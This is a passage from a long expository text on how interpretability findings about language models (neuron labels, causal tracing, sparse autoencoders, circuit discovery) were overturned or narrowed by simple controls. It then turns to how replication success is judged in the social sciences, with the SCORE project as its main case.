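Bolukbasi and colleagues drew about 625,000 sentences from four collections and had two people look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a *random direction*, an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer. The rest contained sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know whether the sentences in a set had been chosen by activation or at random.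 Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for single neurons (80%), 27 of 33 for random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 for random sentences (14%).

The figure for random directions matters most because it shows that arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons. Without it, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence that neurons have meanings, since the low rate for random sentences shows that the annotators were not simply imagining patterns everywhere. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

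Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activity, so questions about songs end up close together, and so do sentences about battles. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and therefore to resemble one another. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. The annotators also introduced some error, since the most generous found nearly three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

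BERT's neurons do carry some consistent information, but reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find it. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. For about 1.6% of the combinations of neuron and word, the trend was steady and in the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Most of these words were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are".

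*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by studying neurons associated with predicting one particular next word, whose role should depend less on the surrounding text, and by drawing examples from a deliberately varied collection. The paper acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activity only in one kind of text.

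### Where a model stores a fact

Causal tracing is meant to find the layer of a language model that holds a particular fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then adds random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which in this example lowered the probability to 0.001. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores the original activity at one place in the network. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that place must have carried information about the answer.

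Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, found the largest average effects in the early to middle layers and used this result to decide where to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer. It works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

Hase and colleagues tested this on individual facts. If a fact is stored in the layer where tracing locates it, edits should work best there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at several layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

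In later tests on GPT-J, edits to a fact were not more successful at the layers where causal tracing had located it. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that researchers normally edit, but edits to those facts still succeeded. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which did not show whether tracing predicted the success of individual edits.

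Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. That left little other variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also looked for a connection by changing the editing task in four ways. Tracing was related to success in one version, which used the same noisy input as tracing and asked for the same correct answer. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

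Causal tracing may still show where information about a fact passes through the model. Editing any layer along that path can change the model's output, even if the fact is stored elsewhere, so a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues note that many other studies had used successful edits to confirm a location without trying the same edit elsewhere.

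### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were in part an answer to the trouble with single neurons. If one neuron responds to several unrelated things, perhaps the network spreads each concept over many neurons, and the right mixtures would have clearer meanings than the neurons do. An autoencoder learns a set of mixtures from the data. It takes the activity x of one layer, a list of N numbers, and turns it into a longer list f of M features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features that remain. In a common version, training minimises

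(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

where λ sets how strongly to penalise the use of many features at once. A researcher then reads the inputs that activate each feature and gives it a name. The hope was that the features would amount to a dictionary of the concepts the network uses.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified this feature, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Changing the feature therefore changed the model's behaviour as expected from its name, which is better evidence than a list of the sentences that activate it most. It does not show that the other features work as well, or that the full set matches the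 network's own concepts. The autoencoder that produces the features is trained to reconstruct the network's activity using few of them at a time, and it can do that with features the network never uses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, the same control that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They used an automated procedure to name each feature and test whether the name predicted when the feature would be active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from trained models.

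A random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Paris" even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. The feature is correctly named, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model learned. The result shows that the score is not good evidence of learned concepts, not that trained models lack them. Heap and colleagues recommended also measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for a single word is much easier to get from a random network than one for an idea expressed in many different words.

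Researchers can also judge the features by whether they help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used them to train probes under conditions where good features should help most, such as very few training examples, mislabelled examples, or test data unlike the training data. Probes built on autoencoder features sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The team also thought at first that the features were good at exposing faulty labels and misleading correlations in a dataset, but then found that simpler methods could do much the same.

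Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe on the model's raw activity worked very well, even on kinds of request absent from the probe's training data. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse on those unfamiliar requests, so the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but they used different tasks, and both compared autoencoders with a strong, simple alternative, which earlier work had often left out.

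Defenders reply that these tests judge autoencoders on the wrong job. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so the researcher must already know what to look for, and a classifier trained directly on those labels can be expected to do better than an autoencoder. But someone who wants to know why some headlines attract more readers than others doesn't yet know what to label. An autoencoder can supply candidate features, such as whether a headline is phrased as a question, which the researcher can then test on new headlines. It hardly matters for this purpose whether the network itself uses the feature in its reasoning, so the results from random networks do little to weaken the case for using autoencoders this way.

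Researchers originally hoped that autoencoder features would help them understand and control a network, but the evidence for this remains mixed. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that researchers cannot yet rely on these features to correct a model's faults. Turning a feature up or down may work on one input and fail on another, or have side effects. Several different features can also appear to control the same behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to decide which is the real cause.

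The features also depend on the text. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat-formatted text, but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also give the example of an autoencoder trained on text in which gender and profession always go together. It might learn one feature for both, and a developer who adjusted that feature to remove a bias could fail on text where the two don't go together. Single neurons in BERT had the same problem, and autoencoders were supposed to improve on single neurons.

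Lee and colleagues also cite favourable results. In one, developers used Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on computer code, to adjust features for regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text), which improved a model's performance on tasks involving them. There is also some evidence, which they cite, that autoencoders trained on different models find partly similar concepts, organised in similar ways. A feature that recurs in independently trained models is less likely to be an accident of one model. But recurrence by itself doesn't rule out the explanation that applies to random networks, since different models process similar text.

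As of 2026, it is defensible to claim that sparse autoencoders often produce features people can name, that adjusting some of these features usefully changes a model's behaviour, and that the autoencoders can suggest new hypotheses. The available tests do not support the claims that features with high naming scores are the concepts a network has learned, or that autoencoders generally detect known concepts better than simpler methods do.

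### False claims and claims that were too broad

In all five cases, people accepted a plausible interpretation before anyone had run a simple control. The controls were a network with random weights, equal attention to every word, a random direction, an edit at a different layer, and an ordinary probe. None required a new theory, and most took little work compared with developing the methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes saliency maps and attention as going through the same stages, from an appealing idea to development to experiments that cast doubt on whether they worked.

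Some of the claims were false, including that neuron 221 is a neuron for song titles and that causal tracing shows which layer to edit. It was also false that a high score for naming features shows that the network learned them, because networks that have learned nothing can score as well. As with the hypothetical "legal neuron", more data of the same kind would not have exposed any of these errors.

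Other findings were true but stated too broadly. Guided Backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned in some of the tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed, but a user can't assume it does for an ordinary photograph. Attention weights carry information about which words matter, but they aren't the only possible explanation of a prediction. Adjusting an autoencoder feature changes the intended behaviour only some of the time. The useful next step is to learn to predict when such claims will hold, as physiologists eventually did with Loewi's winter and summer frogs. Researchers have done this only in part. Jain and Wallace, for example, found that attention behaved as expected when a few words decided the answer, which gives users some idea of when to trust it.

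The titles and main results of the critics' first papers were also too broad to accept as final. The randomisation test turned out to favour noisy maps, and Jain and Wallace's substitute weights were less realistic than they had seemed.

These cases are well known because later tests overturned or narrowed the original claims, so they can't be used to estimate how often interpretability findings fail. A fair estimate would require a sample of claims chosen before anyone knew the test results.

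## Why analysts find different circuits in the same network

Two analysts can study the same behaviour in the same network, make no mistakes, and still report different circuits. Finding a circuit requires a series of decisions for which the field has no agreed standard, and a network may also contain several circuits that produce that behaviour equally well. The best-studied example is the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 Small.

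### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this circuit largely by hand. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small scored the correct name an average of 3.56 points above the other name, and it gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

The researchers then made matching sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single correct answer. To ablate an attention head, they replaced its activity with its average over these three-name sentences. The average keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, but loses the information about which name occurred twice.

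"Interpretability in the Wild" traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once. The search worked backwards from the output, replacing the contribution of one attention head at a time and looking for large changes in the margin between the two names. A few heads late in the network copied a name into the answer. They depended on earlier heads that steered them away from the repeated name, and those earlier heads depended on others that detected the repetition. The finished circuit had 26 heads. With all other heads ablated, the margin was 3.10, or 87% of the original.

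Algorithms can now search for circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses one called ACDC, which starts with every connection in the network. It replaces the activity passing along one connection with the activity from the contrasting prompt, then compares the output with the whole network's output. If the difference is below a cut-off, it deletes the connection. It tests each connection in turn, and those that remain are the circuit.

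A higher cut-off gives a smaller circuit that matches the network less closely. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved one step up or down their list of cut-offs, the circuit's size changed by a factor of about two or three. Redundancy also affects the result, because if two connections carry the same information, the algorithm can delete either one but must then keep the other.

An analyst therefore has at least six decisions to make.

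| Decision | Wang and colleagues' choice | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 templates | Other wordings of the task |
| Contrasting prompt | Three unrelated names | The same two names, swapped |
| Replacement activity | Average over contrasting prompts | Zero, or the activity from one contrasting prompt |
| Unit of the circuit | Heads at particular word positions | Single connections at all positions |
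| Score | Margin between the two names | Change in the probabilities of all next words |
| Cut-off | Judgement about which effects were large | A fixed threshold or number of connections |

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a leading method may find a different circuit when given a new batch of prompts, even if the analyst keeps these settings fixed. It also found that rewording the prompts changes the circuit, because different templates tend to activate different parts of the model. Yet researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025).

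### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way. They retested the Mary-and-John circuit under several of these methods. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness substantially, while ablating at every word position lowered it. Depending on the combination of methods, scores ranged from below zero, where the circuit favoured "John", to above 100%, where it favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole network did. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablated single connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

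A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the whole network's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if the analyst first calculates a percentage for each prompt, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that this second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit could match the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

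Two methods can find different circuits in the same network without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny networks that researchers had built from known programs. One network calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with its activity from another input changes nothing, so that method leaves the connection out of the circuit, while replacing the activity with zeros removes the position information, so the connection is included. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that used activity from other inputs, but graded them against the circuit defined by zero ablation. All three appeared to make errors. When Miller and colleagues had all three search for single connections and graded them against the circuit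 defined by the algorithms' own ablation method, they made no errors.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what an analyst is studying. For the Mary-and-John sentences, an analyst who ablates with zeros is also studying how the network predicts that a name should come next, whereas one who ablates with averages takes that prediction as given.

### When several explanations fit equally well

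Even if analysts agreed on every setting, they could still reach different answers. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. For example, the equation x + y = 10 does not identify x, and measuring the 10 more precisely would not help.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria for circuits identify a single explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A program could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

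The team tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 readings in which every neuron acted as a logic gate that fitted its activity, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. The team also started with two candidate programs and looked for neurons that implemented them. A match required that changing a value inside the program affect the output in the same way as changing the corresponding neurons. Both programs passed this test, in a total of 159 different placements in the network.

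As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The counts treat any difference in components as a new circuit, so many of the circuits may be close variants. The number fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

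Using more prompts reduces the variation between samples, but analysts can still find different circuits when a network has several sufficient pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes these two causes and suggests that when there are several pathways, researchers need more targeted interventions to tell the explanations apart.

An explanation may be useful even if it isn't unique. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that GPT-2 Small would make more mistakes if both names occurred twice. They tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%. Their prediction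 was correct, although they admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

### Running every defensible analysis

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the analyst's decisions matter in combination. The study used a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, runs every combination and reports how the results vary. The method comes from psychology, where undisclosed flexibility in analysis had become a serious concern.

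Mahale studied the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small and varied seven decisions: the rule for ranking connections, the ablation, the contrasting prompt, the metric, the cut-off, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. All the options came from published software. Before the main run, Mahale publicly recorded a plan with 18,480 combinations of these options, or specifications. One of the seven ranking rules crashed every time, leaving 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the cut-off in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 yielded a claim.

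Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers it was mainly in (early, middle or late) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common of the nine possible statements was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%).

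The flip rate F is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that give a particular statement and N is the total number of specifications. Suppose ten analyses place a circuit in the early layers six times, the late layers three times and the middle layers once. The sum is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate F is 1 − 36/90, or 60%. The rate is high even though six of the ten analyses agree.

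In Mahale's data, 73.2% of pairs gave different statements. The maximum is about 89%, given nine possible statements and this many specifications. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their combined edges (connections) in common. Two circuits of 200 edges each would share about 15 edges at that rate. Fixing the metric reduced the share of pairs with different statements more than fixing any other decision, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the ablation reduced it to 70.1%, and fixing the random sample reduced it to 73.1%.

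Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and 27% had 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, it contains only 0.1% of the larger circuit's edges, and pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of all pairs. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the network. The flip rate also depended on size. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more always gave the same statement, while at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs differed.

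The study is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on a second model but had not yet done so. The program that turns circuits into statements is Mahale's own, and other versions of it gave flip rates from 39.5% to 76.8%. The surviving specifications were also unbalanced: almost no circuits failed on one of the four metrics, so 52% of the surviving specifications used that metric. The flip rate gives every combination equal weight, even those people would rarely choose, so 73.2% is not the probability that two experts would disagree. The study better supports the conclusion that defensible settings can place the same behaviour in different parts of this network, even when the circuits are the same size.

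### Different circuits, same computation

Differences in wiring may not matter if the circuits carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence of this in a copying task, where a model sees "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They changed only how common the words were. In the largest of their five models, circuits found with words of different frequencies shared 37% of their edges on average. But circuits found by repeating the search with new words of the same frequency shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search itself.

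They then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. If the network had a separate mechanism for rare words, edges found only with rare words should help mainly with rare words. They added the edges specific to each condition to a core of edges shared by all of them. The added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from.

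In another test, they took the network's internal activity on a prompt with rare words and inserted it into a run on a prompt with common words, and vice versa. If the network represents both kinds of prompt in the same way, it should give the answer to the prompt that supplied the activity. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts had words of the same frequency.

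To check that these tests could detect different mechanisms, the team trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two tasks. This time, the edges specific to one task did not help with the other. The evidence that different circuits can do the same thing is therefore good for copying, and a more limited set of tests on subject–verb agreement supported the same conclusion. However, the evidence covers only changes in word frequency, not the wider range of choices that Mahale varied.

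Mahale checked whether the GPT-2 Small circuits got the same prompts right. Two circuits that each answer 90% of prompts correctly would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated. Mahale therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.015, so Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

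That is strong evidence that the circuits in the study are not all equivalent, but the smallest ones were right on only about half the prompts and barely worked as explanations. Two better circuits could also share a mechanism but fail on different prompts because each lacks different supporting edges. A fairer test would apply Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer and swapping tests to circuits of similar size and equal faithfulness.

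### When a different circuit is a failed replication

Two analysts can report different circuits as enough to complete the Mary-and-John sentences, and both can be right. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. GPT-2 Small has some of this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all its main name-copying heads, the margin fell by only 5% because backup heads copied the name instead.

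Finding B is evidence against the claim that A is the only circuit for the task, but not against the claim that A is enough to do the task. To replicate the second claim, the second analyst has to test A on new sentences with the same ablation and score. If A then scores much lower, the replication has failed. If she also changes the ablation, she may be testing a different claim, as with the network that counted "x"s.

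Researchers could use non-uniqueness to explain away every conflicting result. To guard against this, they can state beforehand whether they are claiming that a circuit is sufficient, that it is the only one, or that the behaviour depends on a particular part of the network. They can also make a claim that a second search could contradict. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear most of the time. In their four larger copying models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance. A second analyst who followed the same procedure and found few of those edges would have evidence against the original claim.

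## What a replication can and cannot settle

When a second analyst tests a published circuit on new sentences and it scores lower, researchers have to decide whether the original claim has failed. Social scientists have the most experience with this decision because they have replicated hundreds of published findings in organised projects. Their success rates depend heavily on how they define success, and a single replication often doesn't settle whether the original claim has failed.

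### The SCORE project

DARPA, a US defence research agency, funded the SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), partly to test how well people and machines could predict which findings would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports the replications.

The organisers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers from 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, all from 2009 to 2018. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication. After that the selection was no longer random, because research teams took on the studies they had the skills and money to do. The teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers. Psychology made up about a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of the completed ones.

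Each team wrote a plan before it began. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including an original author if one was willing, and the team then publicly registered the approved version. Some teams recruited new participants, while others found existing data that the original authors had not used. The median power to detect an effect as large as the original was 99.6%.

The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. If each paper counts equally, the figure is 49.3%. For another 40.4% of papers, the replication found no significant effect, and for 9.7% it found a significant effect with a different pattern. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and chance could easily explain the differences between fields.

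The median correlation also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with variation in the other, so the typical share fell from about 6% to about 1%. Some decline was inevitable because the organisers chose only positive results, which are subject to the winner's curse.

The replications had ample power to detect effects of the original size, but the shrinkage suggests that the true effects are smaller. At the median sample size of 545, a replication had only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, so some of the replications that found no effect probably missed a small real one.

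### Why thirteen criteria disagree

In SCORE, 49.3% of papers replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the original direction. The organisers also applied twelve other criteria, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The rate was lowest when a replication counted as successful if the original estimate fell inside its 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the new data. It was highest when success meant a significant combined effect in a meta-analysis, which averages the two studies and gives more weight to the more precise one.

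The baker's small test can show how these criteria lead to different conclusions. She published a difference of 2.1 cm, with a margin of error of about 1.75 cm either way. Suppose three friends each replicate her experiment, two with many loaves and one with only a few.

| Friend's result (95% confidence interval) | Significant, same direction? | Does the interval include 2.1 cm? | Combined effect significant? |
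|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 cm (0.3 to 1.5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.4 cm (−0.2 to 1.0) | No | No | Yes |
| 0.5 cm (−1.3 to 2.3) | No | Yes | Yes |

The first friend confirmed that resting the dough helps, but not by as much as the baker thought. The third friend baked so few loaves that her result is compatible with almost any effect, including 2.1 cm, and this imprecision helped her test pass. The combined effect is significant in every case, even the second, because the calculation includes the baker's inflated result. The SCORE paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that combining the studies may be useful only when it is safe to assume that nobody selected the original study for being positive.

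The third friend's result is better described as inconclusive than as a success or a failure. The statistics blog Data Colada makes this distinction and recommends a criterion called "small telescopes". It counts a replication as a failure only if the new data rule out any effect that the original study had at least a 33% chance of detecting. The baker's small test had that chance of detecting an effect of about 1.36 cm. The second friend can rule out an effect that large, but the third can't. About 69% of the SCORE papers passed by this criterion, but a pass may mean only that the replication was too imprecise to count against the original.

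Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to treating the thirteen criteria for judging a replication as rival measures of the same thing. The original researchers usually claimed an effect because their result crossed a significance threshold, so he thinks the replication should apply the same test to new data. Because researchers also treat the size of the effect as part of the claim, he thinks the replication should also check whether the original and new effect sizes differ meaningfully. He accepts the other eleven criteria as legitimate statistics that answer other questions.

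This is sensible advice, and it makes the median of the thirteen rates hard to defend. But it doesn't always give a single verdict. The first friend's replication passes the significance test but may well fail the comparison of effect sizes, so a reader has to know whether the baker claimed that resting helps or that resting adds about two centimetres.

An original study and its replication often contain too little information to show whether the replication succeeded. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that the criteria could not reliably establish this for pairs of studies like those in SCORE at typical sample sizes. The reanalysis therefore estimated the size of each effect from both studies together, using methods that correct for likely bias in the original. These estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending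 on the method, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs gave significant evidence of some effect. More of the original findings may therefore reflect a real effect than the headline rate suggests, though usually a much smaller one than originally reported.

The choice of criterion also gives replicators some of the flexibility that weakened the original studies. Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects and found no overall improvement in replication rates over time. They also found signs that some projects had selectively reported extreme rates when they judged success by whether confidence intervals overlapped. A team can avoid this suspicion by naming its criterion in advance.

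### How much one replication should change a belief

Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.13 of being true, as in the earlier example of small, biased studies. An independent team replicates it without bias, with 90% power and a 5% significance threshold. Out of 1,000 such findings, 130 are true and 870 are false. The replications succeed for 117 of the true findings and about 44 of the false ones, so a finding that replicates has a probability of 117/161, or about 0.73, of being true. The replications fail for the other 13 true findings and about 826 false ones, so a finding that fails to replicate has a probability of 13/839, or about 0.02, of being true.

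The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a success = odds before × (1−β)/α

odds after a failure = odds before × β/(1−α)

With power (1−β) of 90% and α of 0.05, a successful replication multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 18, and a failed one divides them by 9.5. The table applies this calculation to two more starting points. Its last column assumes that any real effect is smaller than the team expected, so the true power is only 65%.

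| Probability before | After a success | After a failure | After a failure with 65% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

One successful replication makes an implausible claim fairly likely but still leaves about a one in four chance that it is false. One failed replication almost rules out a claim that was already doubtful, whereas a well-supported claim is still likely to be true after one. The middle row shows how much depends on power. For a claim that started with a probability of 0.62, a failure at 90% power makes it probably false, but a failure at 65% power leaves real doubt.

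These figures assume an unbiased replication. If the second study has the same low power and bias as the first, a success raises the probability only from 0.13 to 0.18, as calculated earlier. The figures also concern only whether the effect exists, not what explains it. If the baker's friend also puts the overnight loaves on the hotter shelf, he will get taller loaves too. The supposed song-title neuron in BERT would probably have passed a replication on new questions from the same website, because the researchers' error was in how they interpreted the pattern.

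### When researchers dispute a failure

A failed replication seldom ends an argument, because defenders of the original claim can say that the new study differed in an important way, and they are sometimes right. The SCORE paper cites a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team replicating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice assumes something about why the original effect occurred, and that assumption may be wrong.

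Some social psychologists argue that social behaviour depends so much on time, place and culture that repeating an old procedure is the wrong test (described in Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024, *Replication studies in the Netherlands*). On this view, a failed replication is uninformative unless a theory explains why the result changed. These psychologists prefer conceptual replications, which test the same theory with a different experiment. But conceptual replications are even easier to dismiss when they fail, because the new experiment differs from the old one by design.

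A hidden difference between two studies is a reasonable explanation for a failed replication when someone can state the difference and use it to predict new results, as with Loewi's winter frogs. Even then, the explanation narrows the original claim. If an effect appears only in one laboratory's students in one decade, people should stop citing it as a fact about human behaviour in general.

The other common defence is that the replicators did poor work. In a 2025 article that Replication Index criticises, Harmon-Jones and colleagues blamed many failures in research on motivation and emotion on "messy methods", such as weak manipulations and insensitive measurements. Poor replications do occur, and they make failures less informative. If three in ten replications were so bad that they could detect a real effect only by luck, average power would fall from 90% to about 65%, and the last column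 of the table would apply.

A failed replication is harder to blame on the replicators' incompetence when the original researchers took part. In 2012 scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they had tried to confirm 53 striking papers, mainly in cancer research, and succeeded with six. According to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), some of the failures occurred even when Amgen's scientists worked side by side with the original researchers.

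Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, identified a deeper difficulty in the 1980s and called it the experimenter's regress. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against him only if their detectors worked. The obvious way to show that a detector works is to detect a wave with it, but physicists disagreed about whether there were any waves to detect. Their judgement of the other groups' detectors could therefore depend on whether they already believed Weber. In such a case, judging a replication competent can mean assuming an answer to the question it was meant to settle.

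The regress is weaker when people can judge competence without looking at the result, and this is the main benefit of agreeing on a protocol beforehand. In SCORE, reviewers, often including an original author, assessed whether the plan was a fair test before anyone knew the result. An author who approved the plan can still discover a flaw later, but will find it harder to call an obvious feature of the design a fatal error only after the study has failed. The agreed plan may still be wrong, since everyone involved may have overlooked the condition that mattered.

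A *positive control* tests the replicators' equipment and skill on an effect that both sides already accept. The baker's friend might bake some loaves with extra yeast. If they rise higher than the rest, he can detect at least one real difference in height. If they don't, something is wrong with his baking or measuring, and his failure to find an effect of resting the dough is only weak evidence against one. The control's effect should be about as hard to detect as the disputed one, because measurements that reveal a difference of five centimetres may miss one of five millimetres.

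Positive controls can't remove the regress entirely. Weber's critics showed that their detectors responded to artificial pulses, but he could reply that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. Still, a defender who makes that reply has to say what the difference is, and others can then look for it.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Weber's critics because they can build a network with a known mechanism and check whether their test detects it. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with small two-task networks.

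### How often published analyses can be reproduced

Reproduction, unlike replication, uses the original data, so it should be much easier, and a failure is harder to attribute to differences in context. In the social sciences, the usual obstacle is missing data.

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), SCORE's study of reproduction, examined a random sample of 600 papers from the same 62 journals and years. Authors had shared their data for only 144 papers (24.0%). The team rebuilt the datasets for 38 more from the original sources and could assess 143 papers in total. It reproduced 53.6% of these precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value.

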